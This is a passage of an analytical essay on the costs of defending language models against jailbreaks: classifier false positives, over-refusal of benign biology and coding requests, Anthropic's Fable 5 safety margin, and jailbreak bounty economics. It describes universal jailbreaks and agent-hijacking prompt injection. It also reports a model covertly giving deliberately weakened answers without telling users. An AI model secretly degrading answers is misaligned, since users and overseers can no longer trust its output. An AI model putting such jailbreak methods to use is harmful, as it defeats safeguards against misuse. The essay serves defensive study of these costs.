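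How the developer schedules the training probably matters more. *Safety Tax* studies models that received safety training as a separate last stage, and limits its conclusion to that arrangement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mixed robustness data into broader training, and Shi and colleagues kept the corrected answers close to what the model would normally write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to protect a finished model from the tax, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. But if mixing is the best way to avoid the tax, a developer that wants to fix a finished model quickly may have to accept some loss of capability.

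Safety training that causes "no noticeable loss" of capability can still be expensive. Suppose that, in the worked example of ten billion exchanges a year, it makes one more answer in a thousand wrong, and each wrong answer costs the developer $0.20, the value assumed earlier for a false positive. The annual loss is $2 million, twice the assumed cost of running classifiers. A benchmark with 1,000 questions would probably miss the drop in accuracy, because a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

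### Robust training or classifiers

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them partly by whether the cost falls during training or on each request. Training is cheaper for a service with heavy traffic. At an assumed $2 million per model and three models a year, robust training would cost a developer $6 million a year, however many people use the models. Classifiers with an overhead of 1% would cost $1 million a year for ten billion exchanges and $10 million for a hundred billion, not counting the cost of building them.

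Classifiers are much faster to update than the main model. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, while changing the main model requires more training and another round of safety and capability tests. Developers can also move a classifier that reads only text to a new model, but they have to repeat robust training for each new model.

Training can be applied more broadly than classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers focus on a few dangerous subjects, but a developer can train a model to resist manipulation on any subject and while using tools. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, which a fixed classifier threshold can't do. Within the dangerous subjects, though, classifiers provided nearly all the protection in Anthropic's 2025 tests.

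Adversarial training can be combined with a defensive instruction, and the instruction, which requires no training, may provide most of the protection. In one test, an adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had been adversarially trained. When Shi and colleagues added an instruction telling the model not to reveal private information after reading untrusted material, the success rate fell to 6.2%. The same instruction held the success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no such adversarial training.

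## The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Every defence described so far sometimes blocks legitimate requests. In the worked example, which assumed ten billion exchanges a year, these false positives cost the developer as much as running the classifiers. Suppose a larger service handles a billion exchanges a day, and its classifiers flag 0.05% of them, or 500,000 a day. That is the rate Anthropic reported for its newest Constitutional Classifiers. If one exchange in a million is a real attack and the classifiers catch all 1,000, only 0.2% of the flags are correct. The other 499,000 are false positives. At the 20 cents each assumed earlier, they cost about $100,000 a day, or $100 for each attack stopped.

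In general,

share of flags that are correct = (share of exchanges that are attacks × share of attacks caught) / flag rate.

The classifiers in this example already catch every attack, so only a lower flag rate can raise the share of flags that are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifiers would have to flag just 2,000 exchanges a day, or 0.0002% of traffic, and still catch every attack.

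Small error rates also add up within a single task. An AI agent on a long programming job may have hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a job with 400 exchanges has an 18% chance of at least one interruption.

### Where to set the threshold

A developer can't avoid these errors altogether, but it can choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C the harm that answering it would then cause, and B the value lost by blocking it if it is innocent. Answering has an expected cost of pC and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The developer should therefore block when

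pC > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + C).

With B at $0.20 and C at an assumed $1,000, the threshold is about one in 5,000. A developer that follows the rule will rightly block requests that are almost certainly innocent.

When C reaches $200,000, the threshold falls to one in a million, the same as the assumed share of attacks in all traffic. The rule would then block even an average request. The threshold therefore depends heavily on C, and estimates of C are mostly guesswork. C is the extra harm from one answer, which is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack. Assuming an attack would do $10 billion of damage and one answer raises its chance of success by one in a million, C is $10,000 and the threshold is one in 50,000.

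The rule applies to the least suspicious request that the developer blocks. In the example above, the average flag has a 0.2% chance of being correct, so the flags as a whole are worth their cost if C exceeds about $100. But some flags may be much less likely to be correct, and the developer could save money by letting those requests through.

A classifier's score also has to be corrected for the rarity of attacks before it can be used as p. Suppose half of a classifier's training examples were attacks, and it gives a request a score of 90%. Such a request is nine times as likely to come from the attacks as from the innocent examples. If one exchange in a million is an attack, the request's real probability of harm is about nine in a million. It would need a score of about 99.5% to reach a threshold of one in 5,000.

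### What over-refusal tests measure

Developers test for over-refusal by sending a model requests that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports such a test in 16 policy areas and seven languages, along with a matching test of harmful requests. The results for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, reflect the standing instructions the company gives the model there.

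| Model | Benign requests refused, no instructions | Benign requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests assisted, no instructions | Harmful requests assisted, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 3.06% | 1.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% | 2.54% | 1.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% | 2.29% | 1.71% |

Without the instructions, the models that refused fewer benign requests helped with more harmful ones. The instructions roughly halved the harmful answers from Fable 5, but raised the share of benign requests it refused from one in 10,000 to about one in 200. If we assume that one sensitive request in a thousand is harmful, the instructions would cause about 300 wrong refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. That may still be worthwhile for requests about violence or self-harm.

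Refusal rates depend on what graders count as a refusal. In a separate test of political questions, Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent models. Anthropic looked at the answers and found that most were partial or balanced. Someone who asked for a one-sided essay might get a short outline followed by counterarguments.

More importantly, Fable 5's 0.01% refusal rate doesn't show how the model handled biologists' requests. The test ran with the classifiers and the fallback to a weaker model switched on, so a request that the weaker model answered presumably didn't count as a refusal. The test may also have included few biology requests. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which concentrated on biology, the model refused 4.7% of harmless requests.

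### A low average and a blocked profession

Suppose that biologists account for one in a thousand of a service's exchanges but 80% of those its classifiers flag. If the classifiers flag 0.05% of all exchanges, they would flag 40% of the biologists' exchanges and only about 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate would look reassuring to the developer even though biologists would find the product close to useless.

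Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers found much higher rates on technical work, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a review of their results.

| Traffic or test | Share refused or diverted |
|---|---|
| All sessions, Anthropic's early data | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | about 8% of tasks |
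| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions across many subjects | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% of questions |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice, once using the weaker model's answers to blocked questions and once counting every block as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of those questions, because a block lowers the score only when the weaker model had answered the question correctly.

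The 5% figure also isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% flag rate, because the first is a share of sessions and the second is a share of exchanges. Assuming an average of 20 exchanges per session and one flag per affected session, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.25% of exchanges, five times the rate for the newest Constitutional Classifiers.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic chose this outcome. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block, much larger than in any earlier launch. Only requests that looked clearly safe got through.

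Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission. The third category is low-risk work, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The fourth is benign work, which includes debugging, reading logs and managing security patches. The classifiers aren't meant to block benign work, but they block some of it as part of the margin too.

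The margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose an attacker can lower a harmful request's classifier score by d by disguising it. To block the disguised version, the developer has to set the threshold at least d below the original's score. Every innocent request that scores in that gap is then a false positive. A developer that expects better disguises therefore needs a wider margin, unless it can make the classifier harder to fool. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unlock only requests within the margin, which aren't dangerous.

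When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the margin included almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked them because misuse could be catastrophic and harmful research is hard to tell from useful research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. In the threshold rule, C is so large here that even a nearly average biology request is worth blocking.

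In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a stated reason unless they turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

With a fallback, B in the threshold rule becomes the difference in value between the two models' answers to an innocent user, and C becomes the difference in how much they help an attacker. Suppose the weaker model gives an innocent user 90% of the value that the stronger model does, and an attacker 10% of the help. With the earlier figures, B falls from $0.20 to $0.02 and C from $1,000 to $900, which lowers the threshold from one in 5,000 to one in 45,000. A developer with a good fallback should therefore flag more requests, because each false alarm costs much less.

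### The complaints of June 2026

Users immediately noticed the classifier flagging legitimate requests. Silicon Canals reports that when journalists tried the model, it diverted the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier fired on essentially the first turn of new programming sessions. Some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026).

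Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, was enthusiastic about Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The angriest complaints were about a restriction that Anthropic estimated would affect a much smaller share of traffic, about 0.03%. Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Researchers accused Anthropic of secret sabotage, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Counting every false positive as a 20-cent loss leaves out this kind of harm, since even people who never met the restriction had reason to wonder whether they could trust the answers they got.

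Hiding the restriction had a technical advantage. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees every block learns which wording to change. Anthropic gave up some precision to regain trust when it made the restriction visible, and it warned that users might see more false positives.

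### The August update

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier on the revised constitution.

Fable 5 became much more useful for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and for some clinical work. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained little. By then, diverted biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, so users presumably also lost less from each remaining false positive.

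Anthropic didn't report any loss of robustness, but its announcement doesn't give the figures needed to rule one out. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. It doesn't say what share of attacks the old and new versions missed, or how long either withstood expert red-teamers. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Fable 5, but it published that result in July, before the update.

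A classifier can produce far fewer false positives without missing more attacks. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking, the new version would almost certainly have missed some attacks that the old one stopped. But better rules and training data can help a classifier distinguish questions about blood tests from questions about pathogens, which lowers false positives at the same detection rate. Anthropic describes this kind of improvement, though its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous requests.

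To test the difference, one could run 300 attacks against the classifier. If it caught them all, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar attacks. That would still be weak evidence about adaptive attacks, in which attackers look for the requests that the new rules now allow.

Two sources differ on what fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, applies it to fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the announcement is right and the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to answer. If *Made with Fable 5.1* is right, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85%.

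With Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards also intervened about 60% less often per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code that exploits them. A developer can lower its false-positive count by improving the classifier or by allowing requests it used to block, and the two have very different effects on risk.

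### Paying to block fewer people

Improving a classifier mostly takes skilled labour and time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. If twenty people worked on an update for two months at $40,000 a month each (assumed figures), the update would cost $1.6 million. At two cents per fallback, as in the example above, it would pay for itself after 80 million avoided fallbacks. A service that avoided 850,000 a day would reach that number in about three months, but a small service might never reach it.

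Developers can also learn from their mistakes on real traffic, but only if they store it. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, partly to identify false positives and detect new attacks. Some customers objected. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have held the foundation's private questions for a month. Anthropic later worked with more than 100 companies to develop a system in which business customers store the data themselves.

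Fallbacks are easier to introduce, but legitimate users whose requests are diverted still get a weaker answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap is at best a rough guide to how much the fallback lowers performance. The developer also has to keep the weaker model safe, because every attacker who triggers a classifier can try that model next.

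No amount of training can teach a classifier to distinguish an attacker from a professional when both send the same words. A penetration tester and a criminal may both ask how to get administrator rights on a particular server. If one in a thousand people who send that request is a criminal, p is one in a thousand for everyone who sends it. The developer can tell them apart only by finding out who is asking.

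This is why verified access gives looser safeguards to professionals who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Vetted users can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions in their field. Its successor is available the same way, and Anthropic invites life scientists and security teams to apply (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

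Vetting costs money for each person, so it makes sense mainly for people the classifiers block often. To illustrate with assumed figures, a biologist who hits five fallbacks on each of 250 working days, and loses $1 worth of work each time, loses $1,250 a year. Vetting that costs $200 would be well worth it for her, but not for someone who asks about a rash twice a year.

Waiting for access may have burdened professionals more than the vetting did. Anthropic described its plans for biology access at the June launch, but when it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled only the first participants in the life-sciences programme. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Students, independent researchers and people in countries the programme doesn't cover may wait much longer or never qualify.

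Attackers can also steal verified accounts. If a developer vets 10,000 accounts and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of ending up with an attacker (again assumed), it should expect to lose one a year. The attacker can then make the requests that vetting unlocked without needing a jailbreak. The developer can limit the damage by leaving its other safeguards on and watching these accounts closely, which adds to the cost of each account.

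### Whether a wide margin is worth it

One objection to wide margins is that they drive away legitimate customers while preventing little harm. A biologist who keeps hitting fallbacks can move to a competitor, and so can an attacker if another model offers equivalent help.

Anthropic's own evidence supports this in at least one case. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding. Since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, C was close to zero and the threshold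 rule would have favoured answering.

The objection is much weaker in biology, where Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". An attacker who needs those capabilities has no equivalent model to switch to. Ordinary users with questions about cell biology can use another model if Fable 5 wrongly blocks them, so false positives harm them less but damage Anthropic's business more.

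Anthropic defends the wide margin mainly by saying that it allowed an earlier release. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company wanted to make the model accessible as soon as it safely could and would improve the safeguards afterwards. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

This argument is strong for users of the chat product. Someone whose biology question went to Opus 4.8 got roughly the answer they would have had if Fable 5 had not been released, and more than 95% of sessions ran on the better model throughout. The argument is weaker for people who lost a long task partway through, or whose software received a refusal because nobody had turned on the fallback.

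The margin is also justified only until a more precise classifier can be built. For everyday biology questions, that took about two months. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. Its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

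## Bounties and prize contests as prices

The attack costs given so far come from researchers who added up token prices or timed their own experts. Developers also buy universal jailbreaks through bounties, which reward people for reporting a flaw instead of exploiting it. Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. If nobody claimed the money, that would show that breaking the model costs more than $50,000 only under certain conditions, which jailbreak bounties mostly don't meet. Inferring attack costs from unclaimed bounties has a long history in security economics.

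### The cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the least anyone could expect to spend finding and exploiting a flaw. This is close to the search cost S for the attacker best placed to search. Cryptographers already judged codes this way, by estimating the cost of breaking them with the cheapest equipment and the best known method. RSA, a cryptography company, had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys. Schechter also credits Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram, who in 2000 proposed a market in vulnerabilities that used government-issued credits. Schechter argued that no government was needed, because a company could measure the cost to break by offering money.

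Buying a single flaw puts an upper bound on the cost of breaking a model. If a tester sells a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost is at most $5,000. To get a lower bound, the company has to offer a reward R for every new flaw, repair each one, and keep the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone able to find another flaw for less than R would have claimed the reward, so the lack of further reports implies that the next one costs at least R to find.

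A fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter suggested a reward that starts low and rises over time. A tester who waits for a better price risks losing the reward to someone who reports the same flaw first. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) analysed the scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the reward resets to its starting level after each report.

Even a sound lower bound on the cost of breaking a system doesn't show that attacks are unprofitable. Schechter notes that a system costing $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attacker can spread the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in this way. A $50,000 search adds only $50 to the cost of each use if the jailbreak is used 1,000 times.

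### What the reward leaves out

The reward a developer offers can differ greatly from what it pays. In its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one and received none, but it still paid participants $95,000, presumably for partial results.

If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and the finder's time is worth $150 an hour (an assumed rate), the finder's cost is $7,500, regardless of the prize.

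A criminal buyer might pay more or less than the bounty for a jailbreak. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a software vulnerability has no intrinsic price, only a value to a particular buyer after subtracting costs such as upkeep and the risk of exposure. A jailbreak seller would want extra for the legal risk, but a buyer would pay less because the developer may patch the jailbreak within days. Researchers can study such markets by infiltrating them, as Allodi (2018) did with a Russian forum that traded in software attacks. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards mentions black markets for jailbreaks but gives no prices.

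A finder may also be able to collect both a reward and a buyer's payment. Ozment points out that a tester can report a flaw, take the reward, and then sell the flaw while honestly telling the buyer that it has been reported but not yet fixed.

### The programmes

Paying for jailbreaks is fairly new. OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its 2023 bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that tech companies still had no formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the $15,000 bounty that month.

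| Programme | Task | Entry | Top reward | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announced August 2024 | ten questions on weapons | by invitation | $15,000 | no universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic demonstration, 3–10 February 2025 | eight questions on chemical weapons | open | $20,000 | one universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, to 18 May 2025 | universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers | by invitation | $25,000 | payouts undisclosed |
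| Anthropic, from 22 May 2025 | universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4's classifiers | by invitation | $26,000, later $35,000 | some attack counts; payouts undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | one prompt, ten biology and chemistry questions | vetted applicants | $25,000 | undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | one prompt, five biology questions | vetted applicants | $25,000, then $50,000 | undisclosed |
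| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | universal jailbreak in biology | vetted applicants | $50,000 | undisclosed |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, from July 2026 | cybersecurity jailbreaks | security researchers | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Gray Swan, October to November 2026 | hijacking AI agents | open | share of $300,000 | none at launch |

OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone has won its biology prize in any round. Anthropic published much more about its first two contests, but for the third, its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says only that the contest had ended and that participants would move to the next one.

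Gray Swan's $300,000 pool funds many prizes for indirect prompt injection, not universal jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for it. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The company also runs private contests under secrecy agreements.

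### Payout per hour in the February 2025 demonstration

Anthropic offered no money when the demonstration opened. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants got through all eight on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, partly because the finder had to feed in parts of the last answer. It paid both advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two finders.

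The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. The payout per hour of total effort was therefore

$55,000 / 3,700 hours = about $15.

The four successful entrants needed an average of 50 hours each, so their combined prize money came to about $275 per hour worked. The other entrants worked about 3,500 hours for no prize money. The 50-hour average leaves out anyone who would have succeeded in a second week.

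In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic divides its top reward of $26,000 by 50 hours to get $520 an hour, which assumes the red-teamer is certain to succeed. In the demonstration, participants collectively spent 925 hours for each one who cleared all eight questions, and 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak. Dividing $26,000 by these figures gives $28 and $7 an hour. Skilled red-teamers should do better than the average participant, but few can expect $520 an hour.

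### Breaking even on $50,000

Suppose a researcher values an hour of work at w, expects to spend h hours, and has a probability p of winning a reward R. The work breaks even when pR = wh, or

p = wh / R.

The table gives the required probability for a $50,000 prize, at the three assumed hourly rates used earlier for expert time.

| Time spent | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour | At $500 an hour |
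|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 200 hours | 20% | 60% | cannot break even |

For the old $25,000 prize, each break-even probability would be twice as high. The demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours equals about a 1.4% chance per 50 hours. A researcher ten times as productive as the average participant would have about a 14% chance, enough to break even with the current prize at $50 an hour but not quite at $150. OpenAI's current safeguards may well be harder to break than the demonstration's, which would lower these chances.

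Competition lowers each researcher's chance of being paid. OpenAI originally offered the $25,000 for GPT-5.5 only to whoever found the first universal jailbreak, and it didn't say in its July announcement whether later finders can also collect the $50,000. If only the first finder can, and ten equally good researchers enter, each has at most a 10% chance of being paid, however weak the model is. If each spends time worth $7,500, they could break even on average only if six or fewer entered.

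A single $50,000 prize can't attract more than $50,000 worth of work from people who want to break even. At $150 an hour, that is 333 hours, less than a tenth of the time spent in the demonstration. A single prize could therefore go unclaimed simply because it was too small to justify enough searching. Schechter's scheme avoids this limit by paying for every new flaw.

### What an unclaimed reward shows

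An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence that a system is secure when more people have tried to win it. Suppose each serious participant has a 10% chance of breaking a weak system and a 1% chance of breaking a strong one. With 20 participants, the prize would go unclaimed 12% of the time if the system is weak and 82% of the time if it is strong. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be about 87% confident that the system is strong. With three participants, the chances of an unclaimed prize are 73% and 97%, and confidence rises only to 57%. OpenAI does not publish the number of participants or the hours they spent.

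Closed entry weakens the evidence further. Schechter's lower bound applies to the cheapest attack anyone could find, so it holds only if anyone can claim the reward. If 1,000 people could break the model and OpenAI admitted 50 of them at random (these numbers are also assumed), there would be a 95% chance that the person who could do it most cheaply was excluded. OpenAI doesn't choose at random, and inviting known red-teamers presumably helps, but it selects for a track record and a willingness to cooperate, both of which a criminal may lack.

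Secrecy agreements have a similar effect. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants can't publish their findings, so some researchers who want to publish will need a larger reward or stay away. Schechter wanted testers to be able to report anonymously, so that even someone who had bought an attack on the black market could submit it for the reward. An application that asks for a name and affiliation rules that out. OpenAI has a good reason to keep working biology jailbreaks private, but the secrecy makes its bounty less useful as a public measure of security.

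The rules may also exclude attacks that a criminal would use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI accepted only attacks in the desktop version of Codex, its coding product. An attack that needed two prompts would fail the single-prompt test, although it might cost much less to find. In Anthropic's demonstration, three of the four people who got all the answers did not meet the full standard for universality.

All of these conditions make an unclaimed reward look more reassuring than it should. A claimed reward can also mislead, usually by making the attack look cheaper than it would be for a criminal. Many people break models out of curiosity or for reputation, and Ozment recommended using reputation as a reward alongside money. Anthropic named the winners of its demonstration, and Gray Swan invites its best performers to do paid testing work. Someone who spends 200 hours for a $20,000 prize and public credit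 may not have been willing to do it for the money alone.

Legal protection also reduces the finder's risk. An invited red-teamer has permission to send openly dangerous requests, while a criminal who sends them risks a ban or prosecution. That protection may not extend to people outside the programmes. Anthropic promises in the terms of its public software bounty not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but it excludes jailbreaks from that programme and asks people to report them by email.

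The demonstration gave participants two further advantages over a criminal. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so no working method stopped working because of a patch.

Bounties may also be too small to fund the most productive kind of search. UK AISI's automated attack would have met Anthropic's bounty standard and was cheap to run, but the labor to build it cost $120,000 at the salaries assumed earlier. A single $35,000 award would not have covered that, so a group motivated only by the bounty would have had little reason to build it.

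### What a raised reward shows

In Schechter's scheme, the reward rises only while nobody claims it, so a rising reward suggests that the system is secure. OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology reward from $25,000 on 9 July without giving a reason. Perhaps nobody had claimed the reward. But someone may have claimed it and persuaded OpenAI that more searching was worthwhile, or OpenAI may have decided that a jailbreak of a more capable model would do more harm.

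The increase also applied to GPT-5.5 for the last weeks of that model's bounty, so it can't be explained only by GPT-5.6 being harder to break. Before the increase, OpenAI had also halved the number of questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 but kept the reward at $25,000.

A shortage of testers would also raise the price of a jailbreak, even if the models were no harder to break. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill.

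Rewards for ordinary software flaws also depend heavily on what the buyer wants. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional flaw in its software to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times the biology reward, but it includes bonuses for things like a good report and loyalty to the programme. Without bonuses the maximum is $100,000, the same as after an earlier increase from $20,000 that SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. A critical flaw that isn't exceptional earns a base reward of at most $30,000, which is less than the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

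A serious software flaw might expose the data of millions of customers, and one repair usually removes it. Fixing one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, so each jailbreak report is worth less to the developer. The difference in bounties therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's software is two or three times as hard to break as its biology safeguards.

Rewards for the same kind of attack also differ between buyers. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty that excludes jailbreaks but covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to the technology writer Tom Quinn. Gray Swan's sponsors offered 40 times as much for the same type of attack, though many winners will share it.

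### Buying attacks in bulk

Bounties are a cheap source of attacks, however well they measure the cost to break a model. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours spent in the demonstration would have cost Anthropic $185,000 in wages, more than three times what it paid. Anthropic also received hundreds of thousands of chats that showed which approaches came close.

The rewards are only part of the cost, since staff have to check every report. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Covering every hour of the week takes at least five people. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for Anthropic's researchers, five people would cost $2.5 million a year, as much as fifty rewards of $50,000.

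To raise the cost to break, the developer also has to buy and fix every jailbreak below the target price. Suppose there are twenty, with search costs spread evenly between $10,000 and $50,000. With a fixed reward of $50,000, the developer would pay $1 million for all of them. If the reward instead rose slowly, the developer would pay each finder little more than the search cost, or about $600,000 in total.

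If the repairs work, the cheapest remaining jailbreak costs $50,000 to find instead of $10,000. As in the earlier example of extra classifier work, the spending is worthwhile if fifty groups search separately, since their combined costs rise by $2 million, but not if they share one jailbreak and pay only $40,000 more in total.

The developer may have to pay for testing again when it releases a new model. OpenAI's bounty covered three models in less than a year. Ozment argued that testers need a long series of rewards to compensate them for the time they spend learning a product. OpenAI's move to an ongoing programme should help, since researchers can use their experience with one model on the next.

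Bounties could also strengthen attackers. Gray Swan has built a community of about 15,000 people and now offers beginners' exercises and training certificates. Most members will presumably never misuse what they learn, but Ozment warned that rewards can lead more people to find flaws and sell them before they are fixed.

A deeper objection is that buying flaws may hardly reduce the number left. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that data on software flaws couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, as one would expect if the supply were nearly inexhaustible. Ozment assumed instead that some flaws are easier to find than others, so testers and criminals tend to find the same ones first. Under that assumption, a bounty removes the flaws that criminals were most likely to use.

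HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and others, studied bounties with researchers from MIT and Harvard. Their paper, *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, concludes that bounties still help find flaws faster, especially in less mature software, but that paying for better discovery tools depletes attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently. Jailbreak defences are young enough for bounties to help, though UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that the supply of jailbreaks is large.

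Duplicate reports would give a better idea of how many jailbreaks exist. If two groups search independently and each finds 20 jailbreaks, 10 of them in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 400. The true total would probably be higher in both cases, because both groups tend to find the same easy jailbreaks, which increases the overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish their counts of duplicates without revealing any attacks.

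## Patching a known attack and paying for a missed one

Buying a jailbreak helps a developer only if the developer then fixes it, and the speed of the fix changes what attackers pay. Suppose an attack costs S to find and works for T days before the developer patches it. An attacker who wants lasting access has to search again after every patch, which costs about

S / T dollars a day.

A hypothetical $10,000 jailbreak that lasts 100 days costs an attacker $100 a day, while a $2,000 jailbreak that lasts four days costs $500 a day.

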